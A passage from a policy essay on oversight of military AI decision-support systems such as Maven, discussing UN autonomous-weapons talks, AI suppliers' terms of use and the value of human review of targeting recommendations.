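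Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Both assessments are fair, because after more than a decade of discussion states have agreed to write a text but not to make it binding.

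Even a strong treaty might do little about systems like Maven, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. A military could comply by having a person approve every recommendation, however quickly. An expert group's May 2025 draft included a measure to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. If the measure stays in the text, it could set a useful standard for human control of autonomous weapons, and states could choose to apply it to decision-support systems as well.

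### Suppliers' terms of use

A company can also restrict what a military customer does with its AI, as Anthropic did when it refused work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use the company's models for any lawful purpose.

The dispute shows that such terms do little to restrict decision support. Neither of Anthropic's two refusals covers a model that summarises intelligence for people who choose targets, as Claude did in Maven. A supplier could also require independent verification of every building, but it would struggle to enforce this because it can't see how staff use its model on classified networks, and a customer that dislikes the terms can find another supplier. Contracts can also move responsibility away from the supplier, as Palantir's reportedly do for the quality of Maven's data.

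Supplier terms may work better for things a company controls, such as which versions it delivers, what information its product logs, and what it tells users about the limits of the product's checks. A plain notice that the software doesn't verify the age of records might have corrected the reported misunderstanding at Central Command.

### Is human review worth the delay?

Critics of mandatory review argue that it could lose battles, because a missile defence crew may have only seconds to respond and an enemy that automates its decisions could strike before officers finish their review. This is a good argument against requiring a 45-minute review of an incoming missile, but it has little force for a building that has been on a target list for ten years. Automatic defences also carry risks. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's tracking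 and identification contributed to three deaths, partly because units routinely relied on the automated settings.

Another objection is that review adds little because people defer to the machine. Holbrook's results support this, and a hurried approval may be worse than none if it persuades a commander that somebody has checked the target. It can also leave a junior officer blamed for an error that nobody in that post could have found. But these objections apply only to review without time or independent information. The cadets, who could check the aircraft for themselves, rarely followed wrong advice.

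Reviewers may also overrule a machine that is right. The risk depends on what the machine recommended. One person should be able to stop an attack on an ammunition depot, because the force can usually attack it the next day if the reviewer was wrong. But nobody can undo a strike on a school, so a single officer in a hurry shouldn't be able to clear a warning that a building may be one without new evidence about the building.
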